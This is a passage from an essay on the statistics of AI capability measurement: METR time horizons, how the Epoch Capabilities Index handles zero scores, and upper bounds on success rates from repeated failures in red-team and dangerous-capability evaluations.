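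A more likely explanation is that the two kinds of task require partly different skills. A SWAA task is one question with one answer, while an HCAST task requires the model to plan, run commands and recover from its own mistakes. Half the failed GPT-4 runs that METR classified involved either repeating a failed action or poor planning and choice of tools, and neither can happen when the model is only picking a file from a list. Critics could raise the same objection to adding easier arithmetic questions to TIMSS, but it is stronger here because the format changes along with the difficulty.

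METR can defend the short tasks as necessary steps in longer ones, since a software engineer who can't tell which file holds the passwords won't get far with a longer job. But a model could be excellent at single steps and still be unable to string them together, which is roughly what GPT-3.5's results look like. Placing GPT-2 on the same scale is therefore partly a matter of definition. Its two-second time horizon describes how it does on short questions about software, and it is unclear whether that has much to do with its ability to carry out a project.

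### What the easy tasks do to strong models

Easy tasks also affect the estimates for models that pass nearly all of them. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task. A single failure multiplies the likelihood by 0.001 if the predicted chance of success is 99.9%, but by only 0.1 if it is 90%. A few careless failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole fitted curve, which also moves the 50% point.

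In METR's March note, Barry tested this on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than the real one. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Removing the seconds-long SWAA tasks changed the results by less than 10%, so they probably weren't the main problem. Most of the distortion seems to come from failures on tasks that take one to 15 minutes.

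Failures at the hard end can also move the curve. The blogger shash42 gives an example in *How to game the METR plot* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered METR's estimate of its horizon to 59 minutes.

One remedy is to give all models the same slope. Barry compared several methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The shared slope gave the best predictions. A shared slope wouldn't give a finite horizon to a model that fails every task, but it would stop a few odd failures from flattening one model's curve.

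The best models now pass most of METR's longest tasks, which is the opposite of the problem METR had with GPT-2. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Writing harder tasks takes much more work than writing 66 short questions, because someone has to spend days on each task to time it.

### The trend without the short tasks

METR could check the SWAA results against a trend it had found without them. Before writing SWAA, it had measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench alone. The horizons of those models, together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, doubled every 172 days. From GPT-2 to o3, with the SWAA tasks included, horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the trends agree within the margin of error.

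This is useful evidence, because badly misplaced short tasks would have given the early models horizons far from the line. But it is not a precise test. If both trends pass through GPT-4 at its release in March 2023, the 172-day trend gives GPT-2 a horizon nearly three times shorter than the 207-day trend does. The test could therefore miss a threefold error in GPT-2's horizon, which is about the size of the largest possible correction for guessing, but not a hundredfold error.

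METR wanted the old models because the trend from the longer tasks was also uncertain. In a reply to abstractapplic, Megan Kinniment of METR described an early version of the graph that used only HCAST tasks and models released within six months of one another. Extrapolating by one year gave a 95% interval for the time horizon of 30 minutes to two years. The old models extended the period covered by the data from about two years to six, so including even an imprecise horizon for GPT-2 gave a much better estimate of the trend than leaving it out.

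### Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard

Using human time as difficulty assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 METR tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f, which all the models share and which can never fall as tasks get longer:

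ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − βf(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI model's ability, and the slope β is the same for every AI model. A second version of the statistical model also allows individual tasks and task families to be harder or easier than expected from their length, and allows an AI model's repeated attempts at the same task to have similar outcomes.

The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. AI models find a half-hour task hardly any harder than a two-minute one. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian checked their curve by predicting results on task families they had held out. On average it did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, with much of the gain coming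 from models whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. (METR had tried flexible curves too, but fitted one to each model separately, and they predicted no better than a straight line.)

They don't explain the flat stretch. Part of the reason may be the time people spend on instructions, which makes some easy tasks look longer than they are.

If a model fails every half-hour task, an evaluator might add two-minute tasks to find its level. If the curve were a straight line with a slope of 0.86, the odds of passing would be about ten times higher on the two-minute tasks. If the curve is flat there, the odds barely change, and the new tasks will probably only add failures. The evaluator would then need to use tasks shorter than two minutes, or choose easier tasks by something other than length. METR's seconds-long tasks are short enough to be clearly easier, but METR has too few tasks between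 30 seconds and 4 minutes to show where the flat stretch begins.

Horizons within the flat stretch are also hard to interpret, because a slight change in a model's estimated ability can move its horizon from 5 minutes to 15. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that the abilities may be more meaningful than the horizons. After rescaling, their ability estimates match METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. So METR's graph may show well how ability has grown, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

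### Choosing items to suit the model

METR gives every model the same tasks, which is wasteful because GPT-2 has almost no chance on the long ones and Claude passes nearly all the short ones. Adaptive tests avoid this by choosing items to suit each model's ability. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to AI models. They first used the results of 102 language models to estimate the difficulty and slope of every item in six benchmarks. To test a new model, their program picks the most informative item for the model's current estimated ability, updates the estimate and repeats. Each estimate is a posterior mode, so it is always finite.

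Hofmann and colleagues used the method to follow six models through their training. Early in training, when a model was little better than chance, the method selected very easy items, and it moved to harder ones as the model improved. With ten items per benchmark, the method predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark with an average error of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for ten random items scored by accuracy. Reaching a given precision took about 20 items at the beginning of training and more than 80 midway.

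But an adaptive test can only select from the items it has. In the five-item test with a standard normal prior, the program starts with the item at difficulty 0, and the model fails it. An easier item would now be best, but the test has none, so the program gives the items at 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. The result is the same all-fail record as before. If the bank included the anchor item at −3, the program would select it third, after failures at 0 and 1.

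Hofmann and colleagues describe the same limit at the hard end. If none of the 102 models answered an item correctly, the program gives it the same maximum difficulty as every other such item, so these items can't distinguish between stronger models. The same reasoning applies to items that all 102 models answered correctly, which would be the ones needed to measure a very weak model. METR avoids this problem by timing people, which gives a task a difficulty even if every model passes or fails it. But human time can be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI models, as the tasks between 2 and 30 minutes show.

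## How the Epoch Capabilities Index treats a score of zero

METR placed GPT-2 on a scale by creating tasks easy enough for it. Using easy benchmarks that already exist takes less work. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 59 benchmarks into one number for each of 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The benchmarks range from GSM8K's school mathematics problems to FrontierMath's problems, which challenge professional mathematicians.

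*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The paper notes that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, even though GPT-2 is much more capable. An easier benchmark could separate the two models. Models tested on both benchmarks link the easier one to FrontierMath, just as pupils who answered both easy and regular questions linked the two sets of questions in NAEP.

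### One curve for each benchmark

Epoch treats a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a single item. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score a model should get:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which becomes its index value. D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter logistic model again, except that it predicts the share of a benchmark's items that a model passes instead of the chance of passing one item. Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because results for individual items are often unavailable.

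ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4 in the index, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with an index value of 145.4 should score 50% on either. To go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a model has to gain about 13 index points, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together using Bayesian methods. Its prior for capability is flat from −50 to 50 on a raw scale, so all abilities in that range are equally likely under the prior, unlike under the normal priors that test programs use for pupils. After the fit, Epoch stretches and shifts the raw scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Each model's index value is the mean of its posterior distribution, and Epoch publishes a 90% interval with it.

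Before fitting, Epoch takes each model's best result on a benchmark across settings such as the amount of reasoning. It also rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options per question, a model that answers 32.5% of the questions correctly gets a score of 0.1.

### Clipped scores and the need for four middling ones

Epoch AI uses a beta distribution to allow for noise in the scores. Because this distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, Epoch AI clips every score to between 0.001 and 0.999. A model that fails every item on a benchmark is therefore treated as if it had passed one in a thousand.

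The index treats scores below the guessing rate the same way. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, probably because of badly formatted answers. Rescaling would turn that into −13%, and clipping would raise it to 0.1%. The index cannot distinguish a low score caused by formatting from one caused by a lack of knowledge.

The other rule decides which models get an index value at all. A model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling. One that scored zero on every benchmark therefore gets no index value, and neither does one with three middling scores and a dozen zeros. (Epoch also leaves out models released before 2023, because it has too little data on them, so GPT-2 and GPT-3 are missing for a different reason.)

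The index keeps near-zero scores for models that qualify for inclusion. Epoch AI published an earlier version covering 147 models, seven of which had a rounded score of 0.00 on FrontierMath. Their index values ranged from 127.5 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 134.3 for Mistral Medium 3, a spread equal to a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The difference came from other benchmarks, such as OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems on which Haiku scored 4% and Mistral Medium 3 scored 32%.

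### What index value a clipped zero implies

Suppose Epoch dropped the rule about middling scores and a model had only one result, a zero on a benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4. Solving the formula for C gives the index value at which the expected score equals the clipped score:

| Lowest score allowed | Index value with slope 0.21 | Index value with slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 123.5 | 88.0 |
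| 0.001 | 112.5 | 59.1 |
| 0.0001 | 101.5 | 30.3 |

This calculation only inverts the formula, while Epoch's full fit would also use the noise, the prior and every other score. Still, the result depends heavily on which small number replaces the zero, a choice that has nothing to do with the model. Each extra zero after that number's decimal point lowers the result by 11 points at the steeper slope and by 29 at the shallower one.

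Clipping resembles the rule that gives half a point to pupils who get every answer wrong, but it uses a much smaller fraction. On the five-item test, replacing each zero with 0.001 of a success gives an expected total of 0.005 and an ability of −5.75, compared with −0.90 under the half-point rule.

### An exact score or an upper limit

The beta distribution reduces the effect of the clip, because a model with an expected score of 1% will often score close to zero. Epoch's prior for a typical benchmark is centered on a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in the scores of a model that should get half the items right. With that standard deviation, a clipped score of 0.001 on the benchmark with slope 0.21 fits best at an index value of about 124, where the expected score is 1.2%.

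The fit still treats 0.001 as an exact measurement. A censored likelihood, like the Tobit model's, would use only the fact that the score was 0.001 or lower. The table compares the two on this benchmark:

| Index value | Expected score | Fit to a score of exactly 0.001 (best = 1) | Chance of scoring 0.001 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.001% | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.007% | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 110 | 0.06% | 0.12 | 0.96 |
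| 120 | 0.5% | 0.68–0.73 | 0.68 |
| 124 | 1.1% | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 130 | 3.8% | 0.28 | 0.03 |

(At 120, the more precise figure for the fit is 0.73.)

The columns all show that an index value of 130 or more is unlikely, but they differ for weak models. Treating the score as exact makes a value of 100 about sixty times less likely than 124, because a model at 100 should score far below 0.001. But the model scored zero, which is what one would expect at 100. The censored version gives a 95% upper bound of about 129 and no lower bound.

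More zeros make the disagreement worse. Treating four zeros on benchmarks like this one as exact would put the model between about 119 and 128, which looks like a good measurement. Treating them as censored would put it below 123, with no lower limit. Epoch's flat prior wouldn't supply a useful limit, since it probably extends hundreds of index points below the average benchmark. The posterior mean would depend mostly on where the prior ends. Giving an all-fail model no index value is better than either result.

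The exact treatment can also raise the index values of weak models that do qualify. For a model below 124, a zero on this benchmark counts as evidence for a higher value, because the zero is treated as 0.001, which is higher than the model's expected score. The effect is usually small. If a model's other scores fix its value with a standard error of 2 points, one such zero adds at most about 0.8 points, but five could add about four. A censored likelihood would add none.

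Ho and colleagues' original method had less trouble with zeros because it minimized the squared difference between expected and actual scores. For a model that scored zero, lowering the expected score from 0.5% to 0.007% reduces the squared error by only 0.000025, so the zero rules out high abilities but barely affects the choice among low ones. A small penalty on extreme values kept the estimates finite.

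*Domain-specific ECI* describes Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, which still use squared errors. These indexes require two scores in the field, but the stated rule doesn't require either to be above zero. A model that qualified for the general index but whose only two mathematics scores were zero could therefore get a mathematics index determined mostly by the penalty. Its interval could also be too narrow, because Epoch calculates it partly by resampling the model's scores, and resampling two zeros produces only zeros.

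### Why measurements get worse towards either end

A benchmark works like a sensor with a limited range. Like a single test item, it measures most precisely near the middle of its curve. With Epoch's formula for the noise, the approximate error in a model's index value from one benchmark is

error = 2σ / (α√(P(1 − P)))

where P is the expected score and σ is the standard deviation of scores at the midpoint. With σ at 0.1 for both benchmarks, the errors are:

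| Index value | ARC-AGI: expected score | Error in points | WeirdML: expected score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 50% | 1.9 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 130 | 3.8% | 5.0 | 23% | 6.0 |
| 120 | 0.5% | 14 | 12% | 7.8 |
| 110 | 0.06% | 39 | 5.6% | 11 |

ARC-AGI measures models better near its own difficulty, but WeirdML is better for models 25 points below that. A benchmark with a shallow slope usually has items of many difficulties, and the easy ones still separate weak models.

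The errors are the same above the midpoint. A model at 171 should score 99.5% on ARC-AGI, and its error would be 14 points, the same as for a model at 120. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests a way to avoid this problem for high-scoring models. The researchers gave an AI judge pairs of transcripts in which different models had solved easy items, and used its comparisons to predict each model's ability on harder items. The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assigned every model the average ability of earlier models.

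The same approach might help when a model scores zero, since transcripts of failed attempts can show whether the model nearly succeeded or misunderstood the task. But the study used only correct solutions, and its method failed when models changed. In mathematics, it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 logits. Among the individual domains, only coding and cybersecurity had results significantly better than the baseline.

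If every model scores near zero on a benchmark, the scores show that it is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. An overestimate would raise the upper bound for any model that fails the benchmark. If the benchmark in the example had a difficulty of 135.4 instead of 145.4, the censored upper bound would be 119, not 129.

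### Models that are strong in one field and weak in another

The index assumes that one number describes a model's ability, and there is good evidence that this is roughly true of current models. Models that do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

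A model with a higher index value can still score lower on a particular benchmark, which matters when interpreting a zero. In the earlier version of the index, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a value of 146.2 and scored 10% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini had 142.0 and scored 19%. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for patterns in the scores that general ability doesn't explain. One component captured about half the variation in scores. A second, of borderline significance, separated models that were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from those that were better at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models dominated the agentic end.

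Later results fit this pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better at software than their general index values suggest. The shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general values.

The single scale fits people much less well than it fits AI models. Most people do well on ARC-AGI but score near chance on GPQA Diamond's science questions, while many AI models do the opposite, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups. Similarly, GPT-5.5 scored zero on face counting, which three people did perfectly, but we can't sensibly infer an upper limit on its mathematical skill from that score.

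### Upper bounds with four abilities

Researchers outside Epoch have fitted a version of the index with four abilities, which they call fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Each benchmark has its own weight for each ability. A model's expected score depends on the weighted sum, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. This version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a version with a single ability did.

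When a test depends on several abilities, failing every item limits their weighted sum, not each ability separately. Suppose success on the five-item test depends equally on knowledge and planning, so that θ is the average of the two. Five failures still put an upper bound of 1.28 on that average, but a model with a planning ability of −2 could have a knowledge ability as high as 4.56. Successes on other tasks can lower this limit. If they showed that the model's planning ability was at least 0, its knowledge ability could be no higher than 2.56.

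The limits are weaker still if a task requires both abilities at once. The chance of success is then the chance of planning correctly multiplied by the chance of knowing enough. A model that can't plan at all fails every item however much it knows, so its failures put no upper limit on how much it might know. The researchers tried a version that multiplies the chances this way, but the fit didn't converge.

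A benchmark that depends almost entirely on one ability avoids most of this ambiguity. In the four-ability version, ARC-AGI mainly measures fluid intelligence, so a zero on it sets an upper limit on the estimate of that ability and gives little information about the other three. But these estimates are fragile. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so they had to assume, for example, that new releases in a model family tend to improve on older ones. Even with such assumptions, four of their ten runs placed 18 older or smaller models differently on agentic capabilities.

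## How low a success rate repeated failures prove

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into a particular computer network needs to estimate how often it would succeed at that one task, not place it on an ability scale. The evidence may be a few dozen attempts that all failed. These failures put an upper bound on the success rate. This bound is easier to calculate than a bound on ability because it doesn't require item difficulties.

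### The rule of three

Suppose a model has the same chance of success, p, on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails n attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten failures give a bound of 26%. For a longer run of n failures, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Kaur writes about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, so a "success" here is a harmful answer. AdvBench, a widely cited red-teaming set, contains 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the upper bound on its success rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

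| Failures in a row | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% |
| 2,100 | 0.143% | 0.143% |

Halving the bound takes about twice as many attempts, so ruling out rare events requires a lot of testing. A model with a true harm rate of one in a thousand would give no harmful answers to 520 prompts 59% of the time. According to Kaur, bringing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts. For a harm rate of one in a hundred, 299 are enough.

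Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, zero harmful answers in 520 favors the lower rate by nearly 14 to 1. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result favors the lower one by only 1.3 to 1. Kaur adds that for common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. This is correct but easy to misread. One harmful answer in 520 also favors 0.5% over 1%, because a 1% rate would produce about five.

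### Claiming that a capability is absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's paper *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026) turns the bound into a formal test. The evaluator chooses a threshold success rate and claims that the capability is absent only if a model with that rate would be unlikely to produce the observed results. "Absent" therefore means that the success rate is below the threshold, since no number of failures can prove that it is exactly zero.

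Showing that a model's success rate is below 1%, with a 5% risk of error, takes 299 straight failures. Even a model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one success in 299 attempts, which would break the run. To allow for one success, an evaluator has to plan 473 attempts.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential version, which checks the results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough. When the model truly lacks the capability, this version takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average. This reduction can't apply to the minimum of 299 attempts, because a model with a success rate of exactly 1% fails 298 in a row slightly more than 5% of the time. It presumably applies to larger tests that allow an occasional success.

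Testing several capabilities at once raises the number of failures needed to declare each one absent. If a model were exactly at the threshold on ten capabilities, ten independent tests with a 5% risk each would wrongly declare at least one capability absent up to 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by ten, which raises the number of failures required per capability from 299 to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction based on Simes's method, which is usually less demanding.

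A reanalysis of published data found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few attempts to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Kaur audited the size of eight evaluation suites, including XSTest (250 prompts), StrongREJECT (313), HarmBench (400), AdvBench (520) and a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench. All but XSTest have the 299 prompts needed to test for a harm rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. The audit compares only size, and the suites don't all measure the same thing. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe ones that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

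Running many prompts provides little evidence if they rarely bring out the capability. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, a run of the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. Suppose a skilled team's campaign succeeds against 90% of capable models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then favors the model being acceptable by 9 to 1. Getting that much evidence from single prompts would take about 4,400 failures in a row if the candidate success rates were 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, one failure favors the model being acceptable by only 1.5 to 1. A campaign counts as a single attempt even if the team sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to the previous ones.

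### Waiting for the first success

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long something takes to happen, such as a machine breaking down. Here the event is the model's first success, and the waiting time is the number of attempts it takes. After n failures, the waiting time is censored at n, which means the evaluator knows only that it is longer than n.

The average wait for a success is 1/p attempts, so an upper bound on p gives a lower bound on the average wait. That lower bound is about a third of the attempts already made. After 520 failures, the average wait could still be as short as 174 attempts, because a model that usually succeeds sooner will sometimes fail 520 times in a row by chance.

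The same calculation can be done in dollars. *When Success Rates Mislead*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models on cyber tasks, proposes reporting the expected cost per success: the total spent on all runs divided by the number of successes. On one cryptography challenge, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, so each success cost an average of $224. A 1.7% success rate may sound low, but many attackers could afford that cost.

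The formula for cost per success divides by zero when there are no successes, but the rule of three still puts a lower bound on that cost at a third of the money spent. If a model keeps failing a task until the evaluator has spent $10,000, a success costs at least about $3,300 on average. If the evaluator stops after $2, the bound is only 67 cents. This supports Irregular's advice to report how much evaluators spent on an unsolved task before stopping. Irregular also treats a complete lack of successes as a likely capability threshold, but a small test is too weak to support that. A model with the 1.7% success rate from the cryptography challenge would fail 100 runs in a row 18% of the time.

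Each attempt also has a limit on steps or computing power. Irregular stopped runs on the cryptography challenge after 100 steps, but allowed 1,000 on another. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising such limits changes measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. A bound from attempts with a small limit therefore applies only to attempts with that limit, and a model that fails 500 of them might still succeed on its first attempt with a higher one.

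### Half-lives for long tasks

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied survival analysis to the length of tasks. In this model, an AI agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake during each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the task's length:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. Each added half-life of work halves the chance of success, and doubling the length of a task squares that chance. An agent that passes 50% of one-hour tasks would pass 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. This pattern would arise if a task were a chain of small steps, any of which could ruin the attempt.

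If an agent fails an eight-hour task eight times, the upper bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%. To find the half-life, we solve 2^(−8/h) = 0.31, which gives about 4.8 hours. Other records give these bounds:

| Record | 95% upper bound on the half-life |
|---|---|
| One failure on an eight-hour task | 108 hours |
| Eight failures on an eight-hour task | 4.8 hours |
| Eighty failures on an eight-hour task | 1.7 hours |
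| Eight failures on a one-hour task | 36 minutes |

Eight failures on a one-hour task set a tighter upper limit on a model's ability than eighty failures on an eight-hour task because, as on the five-item test, failing an easier task is more informative.

The bounds also depend on the shape of the curve, and Ord has since changed his mind about it. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord now thinks the chance of failure per minute declines as a task goes on. Zhao also cites Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible survival curve, the Weibull, whose shape parameter is 1 when the failure rate is constant and lower when it declines. Hamilton's estimates for leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9. With those values, eight failures on an eight-hour task would put an upper bound of 3.4 to 4.5 hours on the 50% horizon. A logistic curve like METR's, with a slope of 0.86, would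 give 3.2 hours. The choice of curve changes the bound by up to a third, and more if the evaluator extrapolates to much shorter or longer tasks.

Zhao shows that the apparent decline in the failure rate may come from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It would pass 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. If a single constant failure rate applied to all tasks, an agent that passed 45% of four-hour tasks would pass only 20% of eight-hour tasks. The agent's failure rate therefore seems to fall with time, although it stays constant throughout each task.

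Repeated runs can help separate these explanations. If each task has its own constant failure rate, two runs of a task will both succeed as often as a single run on tasks twice as long. But this comparison assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a whole one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models. Both models did worse on the same first steps when Zhao asked for twice as many.

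### Why repeated attempts count for less than they seem

In the example with two half-lives, the agent fails all eight attempts at a single eight-hour task 48% of the time. If each attempt is at a different eight-hour task, it fails all eight only 3% of the time. The first figure is higher because the evaluator may have picked a hard task for all eight attempts.

METR's data show a similar pattern. Nguyen and Fithian counted how often all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome. This would happen about 60% of the time if the runs were independent and their success rates depended only on the model and the task's length, but it happened 83% of the time.

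To allow for this, Nguyen and Fithian use a beta-binomial distribution. Each pairing of a model with a task gets its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean μ, and the correlation ρ sets how far these rates spread towards 0 and 1. The chance of failing n times in a row is

P(n failures) = ∏ [(1 − μ)(1 − ρ) + jρ] / [(1 − ρ) + jρ], for j = 0 to n − 1

If, for illustration, the mean success rate is 0.3 and the correlation between attempts is 0.5, the chance of failing the first attempt is 70%. The chance of failing the next attempt rises to 85% after one failure, 90% after two, and 96% after seven. Multiplying the chances for all eight attempts gives a 41% chance of eight straight failures, compared with 6% if the attempts were independent.

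The upper bound on the average success rate changes just as much. After eight failures, it is 31% if the attempts are independent and 77% if they have a correlation of 0.5. After 80 failures, it is 3.7% if they are independent and 54% with the same correlation. With correlation this strong, the extra 72 attempts at the same task add little information about other tasks of that kind.

Whether the correlation matters depends on the claim. If the claim is about one task, and the attempts are independent apart from sharing that task, the 31% bound is right for that task but doesn't extend to others of the same length. If the attempts also share something irrelevant, such as a badly worded instruction or a broken tool, the bound may be wrong even for the one task.

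Similar prompts cause the same problem. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts written from the same template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 153 independent prompts. With no successes, the upper bound on the success rate would then rise from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%.

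Reports don't always make clear what they count. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. If none had been harmful, the upper bound would have been 0.9% based on the number of prompts, or 0.18% based on the number of responses, treating them as independent. The responses clearly weren't independent, since one of the four prompts had disrupted the model in about half of its responses to that prompt.

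On the five-item test, one failure on each item gives an upper bound of 1.28 on ability. Suppose the model instead makes ten attempts at each item and fails all fifty:

| Attempts at the same item | 95% upper bound on θ |
|---|---|
| Independent | −1.59 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | −0.07 |
| Fully correlated | 1.28 |

If the ten attempts at each item are independent, the evaluator solves L(θ)^10 = 0.05, which lowers the upper bound on ability by almost three logits. A model with an ability of −1.59 would pass the easiest item on 17% of attempts, so failing it ten times is evidence that the model's ability is lower. If the attempts are fully correlated, the other nine repeat the first result, and the bound does not change.

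### More attempts or more tasks

An evaluator with time for 100 attempts could make them all on one task or try 100 tasks once each. If the model has a 1% success rate on every task, it fails all 100 attempts 37% of the time either way. But suppose the model always solves 10% of the tasks and never solves the rest. If the evaluator picks one task at random, all 100 attempts at it fail 90% of the time. If the evaluator tries 100 tasks once each, the chance that every attempt fails is only about one in 38,000.

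More tasks therefore protect against an unlucky choice of task. More attempts at one task are better for ruling out a low success rate on that task, which matters if an attacker could keep trying. The protection is weak, though, if the attacker has as much patience as the evaluator. After n failures, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success in k further attempts is

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

After 100 failures, the bound is 26% for ten more attempts and 95% for another hundred. For a thousand more it is indistinguishable from 100%. To keep the bound at 1%, the evaluator needs about 298 failures for every attempt the attacker might make. (The bound is a worst case and not a forecast. If all success rates were equally likely before the test, the chance of a success in the second hundred attempts would be about 50%.)

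Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, studies the same limit on a whole benchmark. Researchers often report the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, and some want to know what share of problems it could ever solve. Ye finds that when k is much larger than the number of attempts actually made, the data give a useful lower bound, but the upper bound stays close to 100% whenever some problems remain unsolved.

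Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of 100 problems and solves 90 of them at least once. It might also be able to solve the other ten, because each could have a success rate of one in a million. But the share of problems it solves at least half the time is almost certainly no more than 90%, because a model with a 50% success rate on a problem would almost never fail it 100 times in a row.

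Some researchers publish precise forecasts of success over many more attempts than they ran. Ye explains that these forecasts are precise because they assume a particular distribution of success rates across problems. The assumption may be sensible, but a run of failures can't confirm the distribution's shape near zero, which matters most for large numbers of attempts.

### An all-zero milestone record

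Evaluators can try to learn more from a small number of runs by dividing a task into milestones. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this method in 2024 to test whether models could do tasks relevant to spreading and sustaining themselves. For each milestone, they set up the computer as if the agent had already passed the earlier ones and ran the agent from there. They then combined the success rates.

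One task, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues concluded, at 97.5% credibility, that the chance of completing the whole task in one trial was below one in 2,700. Their Bayesian calculation treated all success rates at each milestone as equally likely before the test. With four milestones, this seemingly neutral assumption implies an average success rate of one in 16 on the whole task before any runs. With ten milestones, the average would be about one in a thousand.

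In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues reanalyzed the record without a prior. At 97.5% confidence, forty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, an agent that has to pass all four milestones in a row would succeed with probability 0.088^4, or about one in 16,600.

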